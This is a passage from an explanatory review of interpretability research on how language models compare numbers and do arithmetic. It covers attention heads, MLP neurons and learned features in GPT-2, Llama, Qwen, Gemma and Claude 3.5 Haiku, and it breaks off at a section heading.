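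To test the whole circuit, they gave the normal prompt only to the routes in the circuit and the 01 prompt to the rest of the model. The score was 72.7%, close to the original 81.7%. When they swapped the two prompts, the score fell to −36.6%. The circuit is therefore nearly enough to do the task, and the model can't do the task without it. Researchers still use the circuit as a reference case, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) labels its four MLP layers the "Greater-Than Computer".

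### What the heads and the MLP layers write

At the last position, the heads in the circuit attend to the last two digits of the start year. Hanna and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to these heads' outputs. For a prompt with 1732, the highest-scoring token was "32". The heads therefore mainly copy the start year, which would be a wrong answer, instead of promoting larger numbers directly as successor heads do.

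The vectors the heads copy depend mostly on MLP layers 0 to 3 at the start year's position, much as successor heads depend on the first MLP layer.

In the later MLP layers, the projection gives a different pattern. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the years after the start year, whatever that year is. MLP layer 11 raises roughly the next 50 years, which limits how long the event can last. MLP layer 8 mainly affects the score of the start year itself, so it doesn't appear to make the comparison. Its effect on the answer comes mostly through the MLP layers after it:

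| Layer patched | Fall in performance, direct route only | Fall in performance, routes through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP layer 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP layer 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP layer 11 is the last layer, so it can only affect the output directly. The comparison seems to build up over several layers, with MLP layer 10 contributing most to the final scores.

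It is less clear which form of the number the MLP layers rely on. In a two-dimensional plot of their inputs, the start years appear in order along a curve, but removing those two dimensions had little effect on performance. Removing all the information about the year that a linear probe could read from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. If the heads supply the year, some information about it must reach the MLP layers in another form or by another route.

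### How neurons add up to a threshold

Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct route of each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10. Most neurons had almost no effect on the score, and the few that mattered have different patterns. The third most important neuron contributes nothing when the start year is between about 10 and 50, but has a distinct pattern for other start years. The fourth raises later years regardless of the start year. The tenth lowers every year when the start year is in about the last ten years of the century, when few correct answers remain.

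No single neuron could compute "greater than" here, because its fixed output vector always favours the same years. The correct answers depend on the starting year, since 40 is correct after 1732 but wrong after 1755.

Several neurons can compare two years through the sum of their outputs. Suppose neuron A fires when the start year is below 25 and raises the scores of end years 25 to 49. Neuron B fires when the start year is below 50 and raises the scores of 50 to 74, and neuron C fires when it is below 75 and raises the scores of 75 to 99. Each neuron has an activation of 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise.

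| Start year | Neurons that fire | Score of 00–24 | Score of 25–49 | Score of 50–74 | Score of 75–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 49 | B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 74 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the scores rise immediately after the start year. Each neuron promotes only one range of years, and the threshold moves because a different set of neurons fires.

Three neurons give a coarse result. For example, neuron A doesn't fire for a start year of 32, so 40 gets no support although it is correct. More neurons with narrower or overlapping ranges would fill such gaps. Similarly, in the real layer, the ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of "greater than", and the top 100 or 200 (at most 6.5% of the layer) produce a consistent step between the start year and the next one.

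Some of these neurons partly meet the tests for a clean correspondence, since they promote recognisable sets of years and have a measurable causal effect. How selective they are is unknown, because the analysis covered only prompts of this kind. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats the analysis with learned features instead of neurons.

### Where the circuit applies and where it misfires

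The circuit also works on prompts about things other than the duration of events. On a prompt about a price that ranges "from $ 17YY to $ 17", where YY stands for two digits, the circuit alone recovered 88.9% of the model's performance. On a list of increasing numbers it recovered only 67.8%, but adding MLP layer 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

The same circuit also produces errors. If the prompt gives the year a war ended and asks for the year it started, GPT-2 small still predicts a later year. On "17YY is smaller than 17", it repeats YY, although the circuit could supply a correct answer. "Greater than" therefore describes well which years the circuit promotes, but the model doesn't reliably apply that relation when the sentence calls for it.

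Hanna and colleagues leave open whether the MLP layers compare magnitudes at all. The layers could instead store a memorised list of later years for each start year, and the tests above would give much the same results. The researchers think the mechanism probably lies between memorisation and a general ability to compare.

A more recent analysis of GPT-2 small gives attention heads a larger role. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for components that matter for comparing numbers but not for ten other tasks. They conclude that head 1 of layer 9 and head 7 of layer 10 drive the comparison. Only the first is in the 2023 circuit. Keeping only the directions associated with these two heads widened the gap between right and wrong answers by 0.32 for years and 0.40 for prices. Doing the same for nine heads in the first three layers, which matter for all 12 tasks, widened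 it by 0.99 and 0.86.

This result is consistent with the earlier division of work between heads and MLP layers, because an MLP layer could do most of the comparing and still not count as specific to comparison if it also takes part in many other tasks. The method also divides each matrix's share by its number of weights, so an MLP matrix with 200 relevant neurons out of 3,072 could rank low.

### Six models from three families

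GPT-2 small was already old in 2023, and its circuit might be unique to it. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, tested six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They used four Qwen models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The prompts looked like "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", with random four-digit numbers, and every model answered correctly at least 98% of the time.

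For activation patching, they swapped the two numbers, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". Then, at the last position, they restored the output of one head at a time. A score of 0 means the head had no effect, and 1 means it restored the full difference between the prompts.

They also plotted the residual stream at successive layers, along the two directions of greatest variation, to find out when the answer appears. If the "Yes" and "No" prompts form separate groups at a layer, the stream already contains the answer there.

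| Model | Three highest head scores | Layer of the top head | First layer whose input separates "Yes" from "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32, 0.28, 0.17 | 17 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37, 0.20, 0.07 | 24 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33, 0.17, 0.16 | 22 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22, 0.13, 0.12 | 18 | 19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23, 0.09, 0.07 | 15 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 | 25 | 18, partly |

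In the Qwen models, the two groups separate only after the layer that contains the top head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that one or two heads in each of these models write the "greater than" signal. In Qwen2.5-3B, which they studied most closely, these are heads 5 and 7 of layer 24, and they ranked highest for both two-digit and eight-digit numbers. Adding or subtracting the main direction of either head's output shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted, and often reversed the answer.

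In Llama and Gemma, the groups separate before the top head's layer, so that head presumably passes on or strengthens an answer the model has already computed. Llama's top head scores 2.6 times as high as its second, a larger gap than in any of the Qwen models, so Bhardia and colleagues' argument that no head stands out sharply in Llama or Gemma holds only for Gemma. The earlier separation is better evidence than the head scores that Llama works differently.

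The study covers MLP layers in less detail. In the Qwen models, the researchers ranked neurons by how strongly their direct output favours "Yes" over "No". Two neurons stood out in Qwen2.5-3B. Neuron 9475 in layer 30 promotes "Yes" and receives most of its input from head 5 of layer 24, while neuron 8338 in layer 31 promotes "No" and depends mostly on head 7. These neurons seem to turn the result of a comparison into a word. The ranking could miss neurons that compare the numbers in earlier layers, because their direct effect on the output may be small. The researchers did not run this analysis on Llama or Gemma, so the source of the early signal in those models is unknown.

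### Comparison neurons in Qwen2.5-7B

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, searched the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of one of these models, and found neurons that compare. Their prompt asks for the maximum of two two-digit numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The process has three steps, all at the position of the second number:

1. Head 14 of layer 14 attends to the first number, whatever its value, and copies its magnitude into the residual stream.
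2. Six neurons in MLP layer 14 make local comparisons. Some fire for a certain range of numbers, and others compare the two numbers only within a range.
3. Six neurons in MLP layer 15 combine these results. Their activations are positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is.

After the first step, the part of the residual stream that matters is approximately

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

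where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ grow with the numbers. The vectors for the numbers also lie on a curve, but one direction per number is enough to control the comparison. When Hindupur and colleagues changed a single direction at the first number, the model switched its answer as intended in 94% of held-out cases. A comparison needs much less precision than a sum, for which Levy and Geva's similar edits almost never worked.

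To test the neurons, the researchers replaced the part of the stream given by the formula with its value from another prompt, which normally changes the answer. When they held the 12 neurons at their original values, the replacement lost much of its effect. The comparison therefore depends on very few of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLP layers. The researchers claim only that this route is sufficient to change the answer, since the model may have others.

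A single neuron in layer 15 tracks the relation "greater than" over the whole range of numbers tested, which no neuron in GPT-2 small's circuit does. This is partly because the tasks differ. Choosing between two positions requires only one output direction, which the neuron can add or subtract because activations in this model's gated MLP layers can be negative. In the year task, the model has to promote a different set of tokens for each start year.

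These neurons also suggest another explanation for the heads in the cross-family study. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top head is in layer 18, three layers after the neurons that finish the comparison. It could be copying their result from the second number's position to the end of the prompt. Bhardia and colleagues found no sign of the answer in the input to layer 18, but they appear to have checked only the last position, and they looked at only the two directions of greatest variation, which can miss a weaker signal. The two studies used different prompts, so this remains a conjecture. A direct test would be to disable the 12 neurons on the "Is X > Y?" prompts and check whether the head in layer 18 still writes the signal.

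There is good evidence that when GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B compare numbers, attention heads carry the number and MLP neurons compute the relation. The localised heads in the other Qwen models may fit the same division, but nobody has shown that they do. It isn't known which components make the comparison in Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

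## MLP neurons that carry out arithmetic

When a language model adds two numbers, attention heads and MLP layers have much the same roles as in comparisons. Heads move information about the numbers to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers produce the answer. Researchers have traced much of the MLP layers' part to individual neurons, many of which fire for a recognisable numeric pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180. These are among the best-documented MLP neurons linked to numbers, but nearly all the evidence comes from arithmetic prompts.

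### How the numbers reach the last position

The early causal evidence comes from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave GPT-J pairs of questions that differed only in the numbers, such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" They then copied the output of one attention or MLP layer, at one position, from one run into the other. The answer shifted most when they copied one of three things:

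- the first MLP layer's output at the positions of the two numbers
- the output of attention layers 11 to 18 at the last position
- the output of MLP layers around layer 20 at the last position

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether layers at the last position matter because they carry the two numbers or because they carry their sum. They used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A layer that writes only the answer writes 32 in both runs, so copying its output from one run to the other should change nothing. The later half of the MLP layers at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLP layers, measured on a logarithmic scale, when the answers differed, but only 4.4% when they were the same. The pattern across attention layers hardly changed. This suggests that attention carries the numbers and that late MLP layers write the result. Three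 other models gave similar results.

Very little attention is enough for this. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, restricted Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, in three stages while it solved problems of the form A + B + C:

1. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the vector at each position with its average over other problems that have the same token there. The vector for "42" could still represent 42 but contained nothing about the other numbers in the problem.
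2. In the next two layers, layers 15 and 16, only the last position could read from other positions.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last position had to finish the computation alone. (Every position could still attend to the start-of-text token, because blocking that ruins the model's performance.)

The restricted model solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solves, so the model doesn't need to compute A + B at an earlier position before adding C. Extending the first stage by one more layer made performance collapse.

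These restrictions reveal a route that is sufficient for A + B + C, but the full model may also use others. The restricted model kept 85.4% of correct answers for A + B and 71.0% for multiplication. Naganna and colleagues note that this route fails on word problems and code, where the model has more text to interpret.

Work on individual heads fits this account well. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that head 13 of layer 15 in the same model attends to the second number, and head 21 of layer 16 to the first. Mamidanna and colleagues had to leave these two layers open. A head in layer 2 attends to the operator, but the restricted model could do without it because the averages already included the operator. All three heads contribute to all four operations, while other heads matter only for some operations, like the specialised heads in Llama-7B.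 Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needed 20.

The two number-copying heads copy whichever number they find, so any patterns specific to particular numbers have to come from elsewhere.

### Ranking neurons by their effect

Nikankin and colleagues looked for those patterns in single neurons. Their prompts were short problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. In Llama3-8B, a probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, so they focused on the MLP layers from that point.

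They ranked the neurons by activation patching. On "226 − 68 =", with replacement activations from another prompt such as "21 + 17 =", a neuron's effect is

$$E = \frac12\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} - 1\right) + \frac12\left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} - 1\right)$$

Here $r$ is the original answer, 158, and $r'$ is the other prompt's answer, 38. $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement. If the probability of 158 falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and that of 38 rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0.5, so the effect is 0.75. Because the measure uses relative changes, doubling a tiny probability counts for more than losing a third of the correct answer's probability. Nikankin and colleagues report that using the raw token scores instead identifies mostly the same components.

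A few neurons had far larger effects than the rest. The model kept most of its performance when the researchers replaced all but the top 200 neurons in each layer (roughly 1.5%) with their averages. The important neurons differed between operations, so the researchers made a separate list for each. On average, two lists shared 54% of their combined neurons.

Their performance measure is more lenient than accuracy. It divides the score of the correct answer by the highest score of any token. If the correct answer scores 19.6 and a wrong one scores 20, the ratio is 0.98, even though the model answers incorrectly. Tests that count correct answers are therefore better evidence that a small set of neurons carries out the arithmetic.

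### Matching neurons to numeric patterns

After plotting each neuron's activation for all pairs of numbers, Nikankin and colleagues defined five kinds of pattern, which they call heuristics.

| Kind of pattern | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies between two limits | Result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Result divisible by 13 |
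| Digit pattern | Certain digits stand in certain places | Tens digit of the result is 5 |
| Equal operands | Both numbers are the same | 68 − 68 |
| Several results (division only) | The result is one of two to four values | 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

To match a neuron with a pattern, they count the prompts that fit the pattern and call this number $k$. They then list the $k$ prompts on which the neuron is most active and calculate

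$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{prompts on both lists}}{k}$$

The neuron matches if the score exceeds 0.6. Because both lists have length $k$, the score equals both the neuron's selectivity and its coverage at cut-off $k$, within the set of arithmetic prompts. For patterns in the result, they first multiply the neuron's activation on each prompt by how much its output vector promotes the correct answer, so the score also reflects the neuron's output.

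By this test, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one pattern. Some of the published examples seem to fit a pattern very closely. The ten number tokens that neuron 9208 in layer 31 promotes most are the numbers from 250 to 259. The top ten for neuron 9988 in layer 30, a neuron important for multiplication, are all multiples of 13.

The first MLP layer also has neurons with numeric patterns. Neuron 8969 fires on numbers that end in 8, neuron 7101 on numbers above 100, and neuron 6206 on numbers near 17 and 170. These examples extend the earlier finding of neurons with a period of ten to a newer model, and show that neurons in the same layer can also respond to a number's size.

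### Adding 47 and 28 with two neurons

No neuron has to store the fact that 47 + 28 = 75. Suppose that a range neuron fires when the result is from 70 to 79 and adds 1 to the score of each of those ten numbers. A last-digit neuron fires when the result ends in 5 and adds 1 to the scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on. Both fire on 47 + 28:

| Possible answer | From the range neuron | From the last-digit neuron | Total |
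|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 74 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 65 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model outputs 75 because it is the only number that both neurons promote. The same two neurons also produce the answer to 43 + 32. For 47 + 29, which equals 76, the range neuron still fires, but a different last-digit neuron has to promote numbers ending in 6. Ten range neurons and ten last-digit neurons would cover every result from 0 to 99.

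Disabling one neuron produces a predictable kind of error. Without the range neuron, 75 ties with 65, 85 and the other numbers ending in 5, so any error is a multiple of 10. Without the last-digit neuron, 75 ties with the other numbers in the seventies, so any error is at most 5. Zhou and colleagues saw similar errors when they removed the long or short waves from a model's layers.

We can also compute the matching score for the range neuron. Among all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 755 have a result from 70 to 79. If the neuron fires on exactly those sums, its score for this range is 1.0. If only 604 of the 755 sums that activate it most strongly are in the range, its score is 604/755, or 0.80, and it still passes. Its score for "results ending in 5" would be about 0.1, because one sum in ten ends in 5.

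Each neuron in the example detects a property of the sum. The helix account of addition could explain how, because if earlier MLP layers have already built a code for the sum, a later neuron only has to read its range or last digit. Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that respond to the numbers being added. Neuron 1463 in layer 17 fires when either number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, so it should fire on 47 + 28. But nine of the ten number tokens it promotes most end in 2, which doesn't help to select 75. The researchers suggest that such neurons write information for later layers to use.

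### Removing the neurons that match a pattern

If these neurons do what their labels describe, disabling all the neurons for a pattern should mainly reduce accuracy on prompts that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues tested each pattern on 100 prompts that fit and 100 that did not. On the prompts that fit, accuracy fell by 29% on average from a starting level of 95%, and it usually fell less on the others.

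Removing the neurons only partly damages the model's arithmetic, as one would expect if several patterns support each answer. Some neurons also don't fire on prompts that fit their label, so removing them can't change the model's answers to those prompts.

A second test disabled neurons from all the patterns that fit a particular prompt. This lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from patterns that didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 matching neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and at the earlier training stages the researchers examined. The labels therefore help predict which neurons the model needs for a given problem.

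Prompts the model answered incorrectly had more matching neurons on average than prompts it answered correctly, so a shortage of these neurons doesn't seem to cause the errors. However, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the incorrectly answered prompts.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. The ablations don't establish this, because neurons for ranges and last digits could also be parts of a general algorithm, as in the example with 47 and 28, and removing them would damage the model's arithmetic in the same way. The distinction matters less for whether neurons correspond to numeric concepts, because both descriptions include neurons that respond to numeric patterns.

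### The same neurons in word problems and code

A neuron that responds to a numeric concept should do so however the problem is worded. A model's accuracy can vary greatly with the format. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, answers 73.3% of multiplication problems correctly when they are written as Python code but only 21.0% when written in symbols. In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues examined whether these differences arise because models use different neurons for different formats. They tested Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama-3 models on symbolic problems, word problems and code.

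They ranked the neurons separately for each format, using the same measure of effect as Nikankin and colleagues, and compared the lists. The lists overlapped most when they contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when they were longer. The formats therefore share a small set of the most important neurons, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format.

To test whether the shared neurons are sufficient, the researchers replaced all other neurons in the later MLP layers with their averages. For addition and subtraction, performance was close to the full model's when they took the shared neurons from lists of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing only the shared neurons quickly lowered performance, while removing random ones had little effect.

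The sufficiency test left every attention head and all the earlier MLP layers intact, so the heads could still deliver the numbers and the early layers could still supply information about the numbers' last digits and sizes. The result therefore shows that a small share of the late neurons is enough when the rest of the network works normally, not that MLP layers suffice alone. The test also uses the lenient measure based on token scores.

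For the repair experiment, Naganna and colleagues chose problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. When they drew the shared neurons from lists of the top 50 per layer, this corrected over 97% of failed symbolic answers for addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% for multiplication. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90%, while results with activations from code varied more. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost no answers.

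This is strong evidence that the shared neurons carry the answer in a form that works in more than one format. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because the copied activations come from a run that had already computed the right answer to the same problem. Copying them could correct the output even if the error began earlier, for example if an attention head had delivered the wrong number.

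The neurons' labels are less stable across formats than their causal effects. In Llama-3-8B, 784 neurons were important for addition in all three formats (symbols, words and code), and 594 of them matched some pattern. 53.9% had exactly the same set of pattern types in every format, and the average across the four operations was 30.6%. For addition, randomly shuffling the labels gave 5.2%, so the agreement is well above chance. But some neurons that match one type of pattern in symbols match a different or additional type in words or code.

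### Steering the answer one digit at a time

*Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) started with the 320 neurons in Llama3-8B that had the largest effect on addition. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while setting 320 random neurons to zero left it at 92.1%. Making a model give a particular wrong answer is a harder test than making it fail.

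They then trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the result from these neurons' activations, and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To change the answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they set the 50 most important neurons for results ending in 6 to zero, and the 50 most important for results ending in 7 to their average activation on sums ending in 7.

This procedure produced the intended last digit in 81.4% of cases and the intended tens digit in 68.1%. It produced the intended hundreds digit in only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons instead of 50. Steering the last digit worked less well in the other models, succeeding in 49.4% of cases in Llama3.2-3B and 42.3% in Llama3-70B. Du and colleagues also used the procedure on 388 sums that Llama3-8B had got wrong, and it corrected 213 of them.

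The success rate depended strongly on which digit they replaced. These are the rates for changing a last digit to 9:

| Original last digit | Steps to 9 around a circle of ten digits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 95.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 93.4% |
| 7 | 2 | 84.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 91.3% |
| 6 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 69.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 58.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 36.8% |

The rates for 9 mostly follow a circle, where 0 is next to 9, rather than a number line, where 0 is the furthest digit from 9. Du and colleagues suggest a connection with the helix, which includes such a circle. The neurons' responses to neighbouring digits therefore seem to overlap, rather than being separate for each digit.

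Many neurons must also be on the lists for more than one digit. The researchers chose 50 neurons for each of the ten digits from only 320, and ten separate groups would need 500.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons that each handle one digit position. They scored every neuron in the relevant MLP layers by how well its activation distinguished between different additions at one position. In 347 + 231, the additions are 7 + 1 in the units position, 4 + 3 in the tens and 3 + 2 in the hundreds.

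They then swapped the activations of one group between two sums. If the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 replaces the one in 347 + 231 = 578, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, the swap produced exactly the intended change in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates in Llama 3 70B were about half as high. Baeumel and colleagues see this as evidence of a digit-by-digit method, more structured than a collection of heuristics.

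The groups are too large to support a claim about individual neurons. On average, 60.3% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the groups for addition. A group could encode the units digit even if none of its neurons represented only that digit. The main experiments also used only sums without carries, in which the digits of the answer are independent by design. In 47 + 28, the 1 carried from 7 + 8 changes the tens digit, so a separate tens group would need information from the units.

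### How clean the arithmetic neurons are

The best of these neurons partly meet all three tests for a clean correspondence. Within arithmetic prompts, their matching scores show reasonable selectivity and coverage, and ablating or steering groups of them changes the answer as expected from their labels. However, several features of the method may make the typical neuron look cleaner than it is.

Many neurons match more than one pattern, but the patterns overlap, so this isn't always a sign of polysemanticity. The neuron that promotes 250 to 259 has three published labels: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with a tens digit of 5. The range 250 to 259 explains all three. The neuron for multiples of 13 has separate labels for the first number, the second number and the result. Since 13 is prime, a product is a multiple of 13 exactly when one of its factors is, so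 these labels largely describe one concept.

The researchers also chose the categories in advance, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes human abstractions on the model. For example, neuron 1647 in layer 29 is labelled "result divisible by 8" for subtraction, but the ten numbers it promotes most are all divisible by 16, and the final set of categories did not include divisibility by 16. The choice of categories can also change the results. When Du and colleagues applied the same matching method with only the individual digits of the result as categories, 66 of their 320 neurons (about 21%) matched one, compared with the earlier 91%. Some neurons with large effects show no recognised pattern.

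A threshold of 0.6 is stricter for some patterns than for others. A neuron unrelated to parity would score about 0.5 for "first number even", since half of the prompts fit, so 0.6 is only slightly better than chance. For "result from 250 to 259", the same score is far above chance. For patterns in the result, the score also combines what a neuron detects with what it promotes. A neuron that fired equally on every sum but promoted only 70 to 79 would get a perfect score for that range. The published activation maps show that many neurons respond to particular results, but a high score alone doesn't show that a neuron does.

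The largest gap in the evidence is how these neurons respond to text other than arithmetic. Researchers selected them for their effect on arithmetic and then measured their selectivity on arithmetic prompts. The neuron for 250 to 259 might also fire on page numbers in that range, which would fit its label, or on unrelated words, which would not. Naganna et al. write that removing arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected, but Nikankin et al. and Du et al. measured only arithmetic in their ablations.

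Stolfo and colleagues compared arithmetic with other tasks in layer 19 of GPT-J. Of the 400 dimensions of the MLP layer's output that mattered most for arithmetic with numerals, 50% were also among the top 400 when the numbers were written as words. The overlap was 22 to 23% for retrieving a number from the prompt and 9 to 10%, about what chance would produce, for recalling facts. This suggests that the layer processes arithmetic differently from factual recall. But each dimension combines contributions from all the layer's neurons, so the comparison can't show how selective any single neuron is.

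## Whether learned features are cleaner than neurons

If superposition spreads a numeric concept over several neurons, the concept would correspond more cleanly to a direction that combines them. Researchers look for such directions, called features, by training a second network on the model's activations. They have used this method to find features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the approximate size and the last digit of a sum. Researchers dispute whether learned features are cleaner than neurons in general. In a 2026 comparison, neurons did as well as learned features on one common measure.

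### What sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn

A sparse autoencoder takes in one activation vector $x$, such as the output of an MLP layer, and has to reproduce it from a set of features:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. There are usually far more features than dimensions in $x$. In a simple version, training minimises

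$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, so the network has to represent each vector with only a few features. A transcoder has the same structure, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input.

| Network | What it reads | What it has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation vector | The same vector |
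| Transcoder | The input of an MLP layer | The output of that layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | The output of every MLP layer, using features from that layer and earlier ones |

A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream can't show which component produced a feature, because attention heads and MLP layers both write to that stream. A transcoder approximates an MLP layer's computation using learned features, so researchers can trace how one feature activates another.

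An invented example shows how a feature can separate what neurons mix. Neuron A fires on numbers ending in 7 and on citations, and neuron B fires on numbers ending in 7 and on web addresses. A feature that adds the two activations and subtracts 1 fires only on the numbers:

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Feature: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Citation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Web address | 0 | 1 | 0 |

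The feature would misfire on a web address inside a citation, but such errors matter little if the combination is rare.

The training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that each feature matches a concept people would choose. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, although several promote "during". Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Similarly, a feature for "ends in 7" could split into one for dates and one for prices, each with high selectivity and low coverage.

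Learned features also reconstruct MLP outputs imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. On text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement made the same prediction 50% of the time. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. When they study a particular prompt, they add back what the transcoder misses as error terms, which they can't interpret.

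### Two paths for 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this transcoder to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid with a on one axis and b on the other. A feature that depends only on the sum produces diagonal lines, one that depends on the last digit of one number produces horizontal or vertical stripes, and one that depends on both last digits produces a regular pattern of dots.

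For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. It has two main paths. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.)

| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Both numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
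| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The two sum features together single out 95, because 85 and 105 are too far from 92. The approximate size already determines the tens digit, so the carry from 6 + 9 doesn't need a separate step.

The features in the middle row are look-up features, which link a pair of inputs to a property of the result. Other look-up features, such as the one for 7 + 8, also feed into the features for numbers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues needed the plots to tell these features apart. They had first looked only at text on which the 6 + 9 feature fires, and mistook it for a feature for sums ending in 5. Every sum it responds to does end in 5, but these are at most 200 of the 1,000 such sums on the grid, counting both orders of the digits, so its coverage of "sum ends in 5" is at most 0.2.

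Ameisen and colleagues also explain why look-up features exist. A feature's activation depends on a sum of inputs, one from each number. Suppose a feature fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, the inputs for these two problems add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature must also fire on at least one of those. A feature therefore can't detect "sum equals 5" in one step, but it can detect one pair of digits, and a later feature can combine several pairs.

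This limit applies to ordinary neurons too, but a neuron in a gated MLP layer can avoid it by multiplying two inputs. For example, if the numbers' sizes enter linearly, the product

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-4.5)\,(5.5-a-b)$$

is positive for whole numbers only when $a+b=5$. A transcoder trained on a gated model might therefore need look-up features for a step that the model performs without them.

### How far interventions support the account

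To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They set each feature in a group to the negative of its original value and observed the effect on the other features and the answer.

Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Suppressing the size features for the two numbers weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. Suppressing the 6 + 9 look-up feature spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers.

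These results support two partly separate paths, but the evidence is coarse. Each intervention changed a group of features on one problem, and Ameisen and colleagues typically chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Their procedure also holds activations fixed within that range, so the method itself causes some of the changes in other features. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence. Du and colleagues' neuron steering shows less about the intermediate steps, but they report success rates over many sums.

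More general tests give mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and compared the effects with those the replacement predicts. After one layer, the actual and predicted effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes.

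### The same feature outside arithmetic

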